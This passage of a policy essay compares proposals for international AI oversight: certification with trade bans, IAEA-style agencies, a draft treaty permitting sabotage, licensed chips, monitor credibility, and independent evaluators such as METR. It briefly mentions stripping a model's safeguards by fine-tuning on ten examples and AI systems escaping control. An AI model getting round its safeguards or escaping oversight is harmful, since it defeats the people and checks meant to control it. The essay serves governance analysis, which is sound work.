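Members would refuse to import goods from supply chains that use AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop selling chips to that country. Each member would write these bans into its own law in advance, so nobody would have to vote on sanctions when a case arose.

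In the Northland case, Northland's own regulator should catch the undeclared training run and punish the company. If it did not, the IAIO would have to decide whether the regulator had made a single mistake or could not do its job. Withdrawing Northland's certificate would trigger the trade bans. The IAIO would impose no penalty itself, but its finding would lead to one, much as a FATF listing does.

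This works badly if Northland's government wanted the run to happen, because the inspectors would then work for the accused. The IAIO could get independent evidence by tracking who owns AI chips and where they are. Trager and colleagues treat this tracking as optional, but without it the IAIO would depend heavily on Northland's paperwork.

A common problem with sanctions is that each country would rather let others bear the cost. The plan has a good answer, because members could make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with Northland would then risk its own certificate. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the scheme, and that their bans would give other countries a reason to join.

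The more the members buy, the stronger that reason is. Suppose Northland's companies earn $10 billion a year from AI exports, and the forbidden run would bring in another $3 billion. If members buy 20% of the exports, losing the certificate costs $2 billion and cheating is still profitable. If they buy 60%, it costs $6 billion. The break-even point is 30%, so the scheme needs some large markets from the start. It would also weaken if one of them left, and Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a key state could lead others to drop their bans.

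The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer can't see whether the engineer who designed a pump used an AI model from an uncertified country. An airport, by contrast, can turn away a plane from Thailand because everyone can see where it comes from.

Chips are easier to control than software, but still hard to control. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months by falsifying shipping papers. Governments would also have to keep the list of restricted chips up to date. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the control lists.

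A government could also avoid the scheme by moving the training run to its defence ministry. The IAIO would have no authority there, although a military model could be at least as dangerous as a civilian one.

Trager and colleagues point to the record of similar bodies. Compliance with FATF's standards, for example, rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But they accept that FATF's real effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

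### Agencies modelled on the IAEA

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, had earlier proposed a design closer to the nuclear one. His *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) describes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that, like the IAEA, would help states with a useful technology in return for limits on its dangerous uses.

The agency would police a few "red lines". States could not develop weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, or AI systems that pose a real risk of escaping control. They would have to ensure that every AI system in use could be traced to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer.

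The rule on traceability would help with attribution, which caused much trouble in Syria. The rule on uncontrollable systems would be much harder to apply. In the Northland case, the agency would have to show that the model might escape control, perhaps before training ended, rather than just count the operations in the training run. A fixed limit on computing power is a cruder measure of danger, but inspectors can check it.

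Under Chesterman's proposal, the agency would collect and share information about rogue AI systems. Governments would have to notify it of AI emergencies, as they have had to report nuclear accidents since Chernobyl. He favours a governing board like the IAEA's and calls for a "graduated approach to enforcement", but does not set out the stages. National regulators and courts would do most of the enforcing. The Security Council could step in if an AI emergency threatened international peace, but any permanent member could veto its intervention.

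Chesterman thinks this weakness is necessary to get states to join. "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members," he writes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports him, since it has 191 parties, but it requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. According to figures that Gomes cites, the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%. An AI agency that exempted these two countries would leave about 90% of that computing power unmonitored.

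Brundage reduces an "IAEA for AI" to access and credibility. Inspectors would know where the largest data centres are, check that no chips or models had gone missing, and test AI systems against agreed safety standards. They would come from many countries and stick to the facts. Such a body could reassure rivals about dangers they all want to avoid, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons. A company or government that knew its competitors were taking basic precautions would feel less pressure to skip its own.

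The body would have little to offer once governments' interests conflict. Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran in 2025, but Iran was bombed anyway. He also expects inspectors to struggle with details they cannot easily see. They could probably track the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest, and might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research.

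There may also be little time to respond. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that other countries could react if it tried to build one. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some dangerous changes in AI could be hours or seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. The Security Council took nearly 11 months after Iran's referral to impose the first sanctions. If AI moves as fast as Brundage fears, a penalty that requires a vote might still deter a government beforehand, but it could not stop a training run already under way.

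Wasil argues that an AI agreement would not have to last forever. Under one proposal he describes, a joint international laboratory would do the most dangerous research, and everyone else would refrain from it until the laboratory had learned how to build such systems safely. The objection that an agreement would eventually collapse is then weaker, but nobody knows how long the laboratory would need.

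### Rivals who inspect each other

Two rivals can also do without an agency. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. No outside body could find a breach or impose a penalty. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas, so neither side could inspect the other, though both promised to respect the limits on warheads. New START, the last of the treaties, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication.

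The United States and China could copy this arrangement for AI fairly quickly, because they would not have to agree on a secretariat or a board. If one side broke the deal, the other would respond by no longer complying. Other countries would have to take the two governments' word for what was happening. Neither government could do much about Northland except put pressure on it directly.

AMC Insights (2026) considers such bilateral exchanges insufficient. In June it proposed a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, with a global monitoring network that would use electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and data that companies volunteer. In Northland, such a network could reveal, before any inspector asked to enter, that a site was running at full load.

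The proposal departs from its model, the OPCW. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years' service, a rule AMC Insights blames for a loss of experience. The new body's inspection rules would also need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons have hardly changed since the 1990s. If the new body kept the OPCW's voting rules, its members could suspend a state's rights without a veto, but the Syrian case suggests this would be a weak penalty.

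### A treaty that allows sabotage and military strikes

The most drastic proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban the development of superintelligent AI everywhere. It appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's drafters describe it as an illustration and admit that they are not experts in international law.

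The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. States would have to report smaller runs, down to 10^22, in advance. These low limits would make the Northland case much simpler. Its site may have performed 1.3 × 10^27 operations, 1,300 times the 10^24 limit. Even if the chips ran at 70% of the assumed speed and half of them were serving customers, the training total would be more than 400 times that limit.

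The low limits also mean that the monitor, an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), would have to watch some very small sites. The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full rated speed, those 16 chips would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, but about 73 days to reach the 10^23 limit on further training. Someone with a cluster just too small for routine monitoring could therefore still break the treaty.

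To find such people, the ISIA would need information from governments and insiders. The draft obliges states to protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. This is sensible, given the record of the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has no system of inspections, and Wasil and colleagues note that defectors, rather than the treaty, exposed the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

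The ISIA could keep inspectors and tamper-proof cameras permanently at declared data centres. A majority of the agency's 15-member Executive Council would have to approve any surprise visit to a suspected site. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats, and the other ten would go to elected members, but no member would have a veto. The accused state would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

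These inspections would be harder to start than the OPCW's, which go ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council object. The accused state would also have to approve the inspectors. The ISIA would keep lists of inspectors whom states had already accepted, but the draft has no rule for a state that rejects every name. That seems a serious gap, since the treaty treats delay as potentially fatal.

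The Executive Council could find a violation by majority vote. It could then require extra monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The ISIA's staff could also order a pause in a training run that produced worrying results, and if they could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, cannot shut down a reactor when their cameras fail.

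Individual states would impose the harshest penalties. Article XII of the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. A party could take these actions even against countries that had never joined the treaty. An unauthorized training run above the limit would automatically count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state that attacked Northland would not have to show what the new model could do.

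The draft relies heavily on states acting outside the Security Council. It lists an appeal to the Security Council among the milder steps to try before force, along with sanctions and visa bans, but a state could skip all of them in an emergency. A state could also attack before the ISIA's Executive Council found a violation. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate if the attack met the treaty's conditions.

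This removes the veto, and it could deter a country like Northland. But it also lets the accuser decide whether its own evidence is credible. In 2003 the United States and Britain trusted their own evidence about Iraq over the inspectors' reports, and a review after the invasion would have done little to help Iraq.

The draft contains some safeguards against abuse. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and to stop once the ISIA certified that the forbidden work had ended. But to certify this, inspectors would need access to a country that an ISIA member had just bombed. Iran has shut the IAEA out of its bombed sites, and a country would have even more reason to distrust an agency whose treaty had authorized the attack.

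The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. States that joined the treaty could agree to read the right more broadly, but their agreement would not bind countries that stayed out, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

A state could leave with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to send its large chip clusters abroad or disable them under the ISIA's supervision, which goes well beyond what the Non-Proliferation Treaty required of North Korea. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it went back to building dangerous AI.

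### Chips that need permission to run

A penalty could work much faster if it acted directly on the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to build a "Compute Pause Button".

Some proposals would use attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of how it has been used. The chip records its work and signs the record with a secret code that its owner cannot copy. An inspector can check the signature and learn, for example, how many operations the chip performed, without necessarily seeing the data or the model. On its own, attestation is a form of monitoring.

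A renewable licence lets the licensing body penalize a chip's owner. The chip works for a fixed period or number of operations and then needs a new authorization code. If the licensing body refuses to issue one, the chip stops or slows down. The owner can enter the code by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

Suppose Northland's 100,000 chips had needed a new licence every 30 days. At 10^20 operations a second, the site could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in each period, roughly a quarter of the agreed limit. It would cross the limit on day 116, after renewals on days 30, 60 and 90. The licensing body would have had three chances to check the chips' records and stop the run before it broke the agreement.

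Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this kind of control to an employer withholding tax from wages before paying the worker. They call it enforcement, but stopping a run before it crosses the limit prevents a breach, whereas refusing to renew the licence after a breach would be a penalty. The same device could do both, and the person operating it might not always know which it was doing.

The draft treaty would let the ISIA impose a lighter penalty than a shutdown by restricting the speed of the connections between chips. Slower connections make it harder to train a large model, but the chips can still be used to answer users' questions, so the restriction would hurt Northland's hospitals and businesses much less.

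Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready. Chips already in data centres lack them. Gomes, who proposes attestation under a body similar to the IAEA, lists this older hardware among the main obstacles to his proposal. A government would also worry that an enemy might steal the codes and shut down its data centres in a war, or that the designer had left itself a backdoor.

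Even if engineers solved these problems, someone would have to control the switch. American companies design most of the leading chips, so the simplest arrangement would leave control with them and, in practice, with the US government. China would hardly accept that. If each government controlled the licences for its own chips, the device would not restrain a government that wanted to cheat.

The power could be divided among several key holders, but the result would depend on the rule for using the keys. Suppose the United States, China and an international secretariat each hold one:

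- If a renewal needs all three keys, either government can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.
- If chips run until all three order them to stop, either government can protect itself, just as it can with a veto.
- If a renewal needs any two keys, the secretariat decides whenever the governments disagree.

The two-key rule would make the secretariat the enforcer in the most bitterly disputed cases, even though it looks like a fair compromise. Its staff would know that a critical report on an American data centre would be followed by a request to turn the data centre off. Giving keys to a larger group of states would spare the staff that decision, but governments would then be voting on penalties again. Hardware can make a penalty almost immediate once someone has chosen it, but the choice remains just as political.

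### Does the nuclear model fit AI?

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) object to comparing AI to nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of these. AI is mostly software with countless ordinary uses. People can copy it, and many developers publish their models for anyone to download. Afina and Lewis conclude that AI would be difficult or impossible to contain, and that IAEA-style verification would not work.

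Brundage thinks the supply of computing power is easier to monitor than nuclear technology. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs to produce them, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. Inspectors could follow the chips to the data centres where companies train frontier models. A site with 100,000 chips needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide, although inspectors would not find anything there as distinctive as a particle of enriched uranium.

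This is a good reply about training, but it does not help much once a model exists and anyone can download it. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from an OpenAI model by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people can run the smaller ones on a home computer. No agency could inspect all of them. An "IAEA for AI" could therefore monitor the creation of the most powerful new models, but it would need other ways to control what people do with published ones.

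In June 2023, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now, Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and worried that the nuclear comparison distracted people from harms that were already happening. Five months later, governments at the first AI Safety Summit recognized the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm". Their statement was not scientific proof, but it makes it harder to dismiss an inspection agency on the grounds that governments do not recognize the problem.

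The two critics would prefer controls like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, with risk assessments and audits as a product moves towards wider release. Internationally, they favour a body that gathers evidence and advises governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Both ideas have merit and would face less resistance than inspections of data centres. But a national regulator can only punish companies within its reach, and a scientific panel does not check whether anyone keeps a promise. If Northland's government backed the forbidden run, neither would give other countries a way to respond.

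### When discovery might be penalty enough

Some agreements may need no formal penalty. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain the development and release of such systems in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

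A simple example shows how monitoring could support this kind of restraint. Suppose each country gains 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point a year if both race. A country that races alone gains 4, and its rival gets nothing. Over ten years, each country gets 30 points if both keep the agreement. A country that cheats gets 4 points a year until the other finds out and starts racing too, then 1 point a year. If the cheating is discovered after two years, the cheating country ends up with 16 points. It does better by cheating than by keeping the agreement only if the cheating stays hidden for more than six years and eight months.

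In this example, inspectors need no power to punish. When they report cheating, the other country stops holding back, and that is the penalty. But this works only if the other country can catch up. If a secret head start of a few months gave the cheating country a permanent lead, that country would earn 4 points every year and finish with 40. Brundage's worry about speed therefore matters even when both governments sincerely want the agreement.

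The threat to resume racing would also do little to deter Northland. The United States and China would be unlikely to abandon a valuable agreement with each other just because a smaller country had broken it, and Northland would know that.

### The proposals compared

The table covers the proposals that would create an international body or put licences on chips. Brundage's outline comes closest to proposing a monitor-only body, because he describes what the inspectors would do but leaves the penalties open.

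| Proposal | Who inspects | Who finds a breach | Who decides the penalty | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman's agency | The agency and national regulators | A board of governments, as at the IAEA | National governments; the Security Council in an emergency | Each government at home; any permanent member in the Security Council |
| Brundage's "IAEA for AI" | Neutral international staff | Staff establish the facts; any formal finding is left open | Left open | Depends on who decides |
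| Trager and colleagues' IAIO | National regulators inspect companies; the IAIO assesses the regulators | The IAIO, by refusing or withdrawing a certificate | Member states, through trade laws passed in advance | Members that stop applying the bans, especially large markets |
| *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty | ISIA inspectors, with help from governments and whistleblowers | The ISIA's Executive Council, or a single state that decides to act | The Executive Council for hardware and calls for sanctions; any party for sabotage or force | A majority of the Executive Council for its own measures; nobody beforehand when a single state acts |
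| Licensed chips | The chips record their own use, and auditors check the records | Whoever reviews the records before renewal | Whoever holds the keys | Anyone with enough keys to renew the licence, or the skill to remove the lock |

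## When separation makes a monitor more credible

Most of the AI proposals tie a penalty to the monitor's findings in some way. The main argument for separating monitoring from penalties is that it makes the monitor more credible. Staff with no say over penalties have less reason to distort their findings, and governments may be more willing to let them in. The accused state's allies should also take their accusations seriously, even if they would dismiss the same accusations from a rival.

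### What an accusation is worth

Suppose other governments put the chance that Northland carried out an undeclared training run at 10%, and the agency then accuses it. How far they should change their minds depends on how often the agency reports real breaches and how often it accuses an innocent state. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, combines these two rates with the starting belief:

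chance of a breach after an accusation = (0.10 × reporting rate) ÷ (0.10 × reporting rate + 0.90 × false alarm rate)

A neutral agency might report 80% of real breaches and raise a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases. In a thousand cases like Northland's, 100 states would have cheated, and the agency would report 80 of them. It would also accuse 45 of the 900 innocent states, so 80 of its 125 accusations, or 64%, would be right.

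The table compares this agency with two biased ones. All the figures are illustrative.

| How others see the monitor | Real breaches reported | False alarms | Belief in a breach after an accusation | Belief after no accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| Eager to accuse | 90% | 45% | 18% | 2% |
| Afraid of triggering a penalty | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6% |

The eager monitor catches the most cheats, but its accusations are weak evidence because it is only twice as likely to accuse a guilty state as an innocent one. The neutral monitor is 16 times as likely. The eager monitor is still good at clearing states. If an agency that badly wants to accuse Northland finds nothing to accuse it of, Northland is probably innocent.

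The frightened monitor has the opposite problem. Everyone believes its rare accusations, but it misses 60 of every 100 cheats, so its clean reports leave nearly three times as much suspicion as the neutral monitor's. That would matter a lot for an AI agency, because most of its reports would presumably be clean, and rivals would rely on them when deciding not to race.

A body that both monitors and enforces can become biased towards accusing a country or towards clearing it. If an accusation against Northland leads to sanctions, its rivals have a reason to press the staff to make one, while staff who fear the sanctions have a reason not to.

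The rates that matter here are the ones other governments believe. Even if the agency were perfectly fair, an ally of Northland that thought it eager to accuse would still raise its estimate only to 18%. Governments also start from different beliefs. An ally that began at 1% should reach only 14% after an accusation from an agency it considered neutral. So a credible monitor can narrow a disagreement between governments without ending it.

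### How the existing monitors compare

The historical record only partly supports this argument. ElBaradei had no power to punish Iran, but his caution resembled that of a monitor afraid of what its findings might lead to. He feared what other governments might do, and no change to the IAEA's own powers would have removed that fear.

A monitor can also gain credibility without being separated from enforcement. UNMOVIC's reports were more closely tied to sanctions than those of UNSCOM, its predecessor in Iraq, whose teams had included intelligence officers. But UNMOVIC employed its own inspectors, and Blix contradicted American evidence in public. Credibility seems to have depended more on who paid the staff than on how closely their work was tied to sanctions.

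North Korea is the best case for separation. The governments that replaced the UN's panel of experts both publish findings and impose sanctions, and some Security Council members doubt their authority. But even this case doesn't isolate the effect of combining the two roles, because the replacement also lost the panel's Russian and Chinese experts. Its members might have faced the same doubts if they had never sanctioned anyone.

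A monitor can gain more credibility by sometimes reporting findings that each side dislikes. The Joint Investigative Mechanism did this when it blamed both the Islamic State group and Syria's armed forces, but Russia was not persuaded. Bayes' rule describes how someone who wants to know the truth would weigh such reports, but a government protecting an ally may already know the truth and attack the monitor anyway.

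The claim that governments more readily admit a monitor without enforcement powers is the weakest of the three. Iraq let inspectors in because it feared an attack, and Assad's government refused to cooperate with an OPCW team that could not punish anyone. Iran shut the IAEA out after attacks that the agency had no part in. States seem to care about the consequences of a finding, regardless of who imposes them. ICAO's members did agree in advance to publish their audit results, but they also wanted their airlines to keep flying abroad.

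### When governments vote on the finding

Even with a neutral secretariat, a finding can be biased if member states vote on it. Suppose the board confirms only half of the secretariat's accusations, for political reasons unrelated to the evidence. In a thousand cases, the 80 correct accusations lead to 40 correct findings, and the 45 mistaken ones lead to 22 or 23 mistaken findings. A finding is therefore still right 64% of the time. But when there is no finding, observers would still put the chance of a breach at about 6%, the same as with the frightened monitor.

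In this example, the vote makes the board's acquittals less believable but not its accusations. In practice, the effect would vary by state. A well-connected state is more likely to escape a finding, as South Korea did in 2004, so the absence of a finding is weaker evidence of its compliance than it would be for a state without allies.

An AI agency could avoid much of this by publishing the secretariat's assessment before the board votes. Other governments could then react to the assessment whatever the board decided. The staff would lose some of the protection the vote gives them, since they could no longer leave the accusation to the board. They should also publish serious internal disagreements, which the OPCW failed to do over Douma.

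### Evidence that governments want to keep secret

Formal powers also matter less if the monitor depends on others for its evidence. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied this problem in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). Governments often know about another state's violation and want to expose it, but doing so might reveal a spy or show how good their satellites are. An international body can help if it can use the information without sharing it.

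Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence that governments had disclosed to the IAEA. After the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Better protection may not explain the whole change, because the improvements followed the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, which had itself alarmed governments. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), extends the argument to the commercial secrets that companies reveal in trade and investment disputes. An AI agency would have to handle both government intelligence and commercial secrets.

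The secrecy that encourages governments to share information also makes it harder for the monitor to be credible, because no one else can check what they shared. Carnegie and Carson add that this secrecy gives well-informed governments subtle influence. Without lying, a government can share everything it knows about its rivals and nothing about its friends.

Suppose that, thanks to such tips, the agency catches 80% of breaches by the rivals of well-informed states but only 40% of breaches by their friends, with a false alarm rate of 5% for both groups. A clean report then lowers the estimated probability of a breach to 2% for a rival, but only to almost 7% for a friend. Even if the staff judge every case fairly, a clean report is weaker evidence of compliance for friends than for rivals.

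The IAEA partly addresses this problem by cross-checking sources, as Krawec describes. A false tip about Northland would have to be consistent with electricity records and chip sales. Cross-checking works better against invented evidence than withheld evidence, since inspectors can't check a tip they never received.

### Evaluators who can publish but not punish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, is already a small version of a monitor-only body inside AI companies. It can publish its findings about a company but cannot fine it or stop a training run. The comparison with an international agency is loose because companies let METR in voluntarily, not under a treaty, but the arguments about money, access and secrets are much the same.

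In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

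OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November 2026 it went further and announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Arrangement | Can the company stop publication? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | It could withdraw from the exercise at any point | Non-public information |
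| METR's review of an Anthropic report on misalignment, October 2026 | Yes | Any part of the review |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Any non-public information |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | No, but it can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

These rights did not predict how much the companies removed. Anthropic had the most control over the October review, which dealt with the risk of its models acting against human intentions. It could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In November, under terms more favourable to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of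 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the material "could accelerate other AI developers".

The difference is probably due to what METR had seen. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An evaluator with more access has more to redact, so a heavily redacted report can come from a better-informed evaluator than one published in full does.

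METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This right is valuable because when a company can secretly block a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator found no problem or the company hid one. If the evaluator can say that material was withheld, outsiders know that something is missing and can ask why.

METR's earlier pilot had a similar safeguard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

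### Verdicts and evidence

METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. METR then published its original review alongside an updated one, written in anticipation of changes to the report. So publication alone can have an effect, at least on a company that invited the criticism and can fix the problem by rewriting a document. Stopping a valuable training run would be a much bigger concession.

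Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods as well as their verdicts. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Other scientists could tell which evaluators are good, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

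This matters for the numbers in the first table because people who see only a verdict have to guess how eager or timid the evaluator is. If they also see the evidence, they can judge the case themselves and, over several cases, work out the evaluator's habits.

The November assessment shows how hard this standard is to meet. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but a second opinion would be useful on much of the redacted evidence, because it had several plausible interpretations and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about it.

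Cotra also warns that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A treaty limit on arithmetic operations would be easier to check. But an agency that had to certify that a model was safe, or could not escape control, would have the same problem, and leaving penalties to another body would not help.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies it studies. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

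Other evaluators may work on different terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. The post acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should be allowed to see, or how they should report it. Anthropic also holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. That is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator who owns no shares can still be timid if they hope for another contract.

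Refusing the companies' money doesn't remove this pressure entirely, because METR still needs models and data that only the companies can provide. An evaluator that expected to lose access after a harsh report would have a reason to soften its findings. METR's published disagreements suggest it has resisted the pressure, though outsiders can't see the criticisms an evaluator decides not to make. An international agency would be in a stronger position if its treaty gave it a right of entry and its members owed it fixed contributions.

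It would also need to convince a wider audience. The Chinese government has little reason to rely on an American nonprofit's word about American companies, however careful its work. Brundage hopes for an international staff, and for AI systems that could eventually do some of the auditing. AI auditors might reduce the need to borrow engineers from companies, but someone has to build them, and a government that distrusts American inspectors would probably distrust an American model too.

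### Protecting trade secrets

Inspectors who could reassure China about an American data centre might also learn how to train a better model. METR handles this risk partly by limiting access to information, which it sorts into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

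Attackers have nevertheless targeted METR. In March 2026 they stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a large amount of credit. In May they probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls the incidents near-misses.

An agency with a confidential inventory of the world's largest data centres would attract much better-equipped intruders, like those who targeted the OPCW in 2018. Its best protection would be to hold less information. In the Northland case, inspectors need to know how many operations a training run used, but they don't need a copy of the model or the training data. They could examine sensitive records at the site and take away only the result, though colleagues at headquarters could not recheck the records later.

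The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes to the other extreme in *Plan A*, its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would let the other see all its AI research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice*. To a first approximation, every AI researcher could see or run anything that any other AI researcher could. Nobody could redact a finding about Northland, and scientists everywhere could check the inspectors' work.

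This would solve the credibility problem better than any confidential agency could, but the leading companies would lose most of their advantage. Another reason to keep some information private, according to Anthropic, is that malicious actors could use it. Two governments that trusted each other enough to open all their laboratories might also have less need of a monitor.

### Conditions for separation to help

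Separation helps most when the staff can report a breach without triggering the penalty. If every accusation automatically led to an embargo, the agency would be formally separate from enforcement but would face the same pressure as the IAEA under Goldschmidt's standing resolution. Letting another body decide on the response relieves some of that pressure, but less if the response is predictable, as ElBaradei thought it was.

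The accused state must also lack other ways to control the monitor. If Northland could end the agency's funding, reject its inspectors one by one or edit its reports, the staff would have reasons to be timid that had nothing to do with sanctions. Trade secrets make some redaction unavoidable, but the agency should be able to announce each redaction and say whether its conclusion depends on the missing material. Someone other than the accused state should settle disputes over what to remove.

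Finally, inspectors have to be able to establish the alleged breach. They can measure a data centre's electricity use or count its chips, and a neutral measurement can settle an argument. Proving why a government allowed a training run is much harder. Brundage points out that the United States and Israel, though on the same side, apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon.

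## Deterrence when the monitored states hold the vetoes

A government may still cheat when the monitor is neutral, well informed and widely believed, because it expects nothing to happen afterwards. In *After Detection*, Iklé (1961) argued that detection deters a violator only if the violator expects a response whose harm outweighs the gain from cheating. Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was writing while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban. Much of that debate was about whether instruments could tell a secret explosion from an earthquake.

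In an AI agreement, the two countries with most of the computing power could both block the Security Council's response.

### When cheating does not pay

Iklé's argument fits into a short inequality. A government has a reason to keep an agreement if

p × q × L > G

where p is the chance that the monitor detects a breach, q is the chance that a penalty follows detection, L is the loss from the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. All four are the government's own estimates, because it acts on what it expects.

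A state might think that inspectors would catch it cheating 90% of the time, and that it would gain 3 units by cheating but lose 10 if penalized. The threat of a penalty would then deter it only if q, the probability of being penalized once caught, is above 3 ÷ (0.9 × 10), or one third.

If the state is a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto sanctions against itself. It might still put q at 5% rather than zero, since a later government could choose not to use the veto, for instance if a company had broken the agreement without its predecessor's knowledge. The expected loss is only 0.45 units. Perfect detection would raise it to 0.5, which is still only a sixth of the gain, so better inspections cannot deter the state.

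Penalties from other states can restore deterrence. If there is an independent 40% chance that they impose equally costly ones, the chance of no penalty from either source is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. That raises q to 0.43 and the expected loss to 3.87, which is enough to deter.

| Case | p | q | L | Expected loss | G | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with no protector on the Council | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 3 | Yes |
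| Permanent member, Council penalties only | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.45 | 3 | No |
| Permanent member, perfect detection | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | No |
| Permanent member, other states may also act | 0.9 | 0.43 | 10 | 3.87 | 3 | Yes |
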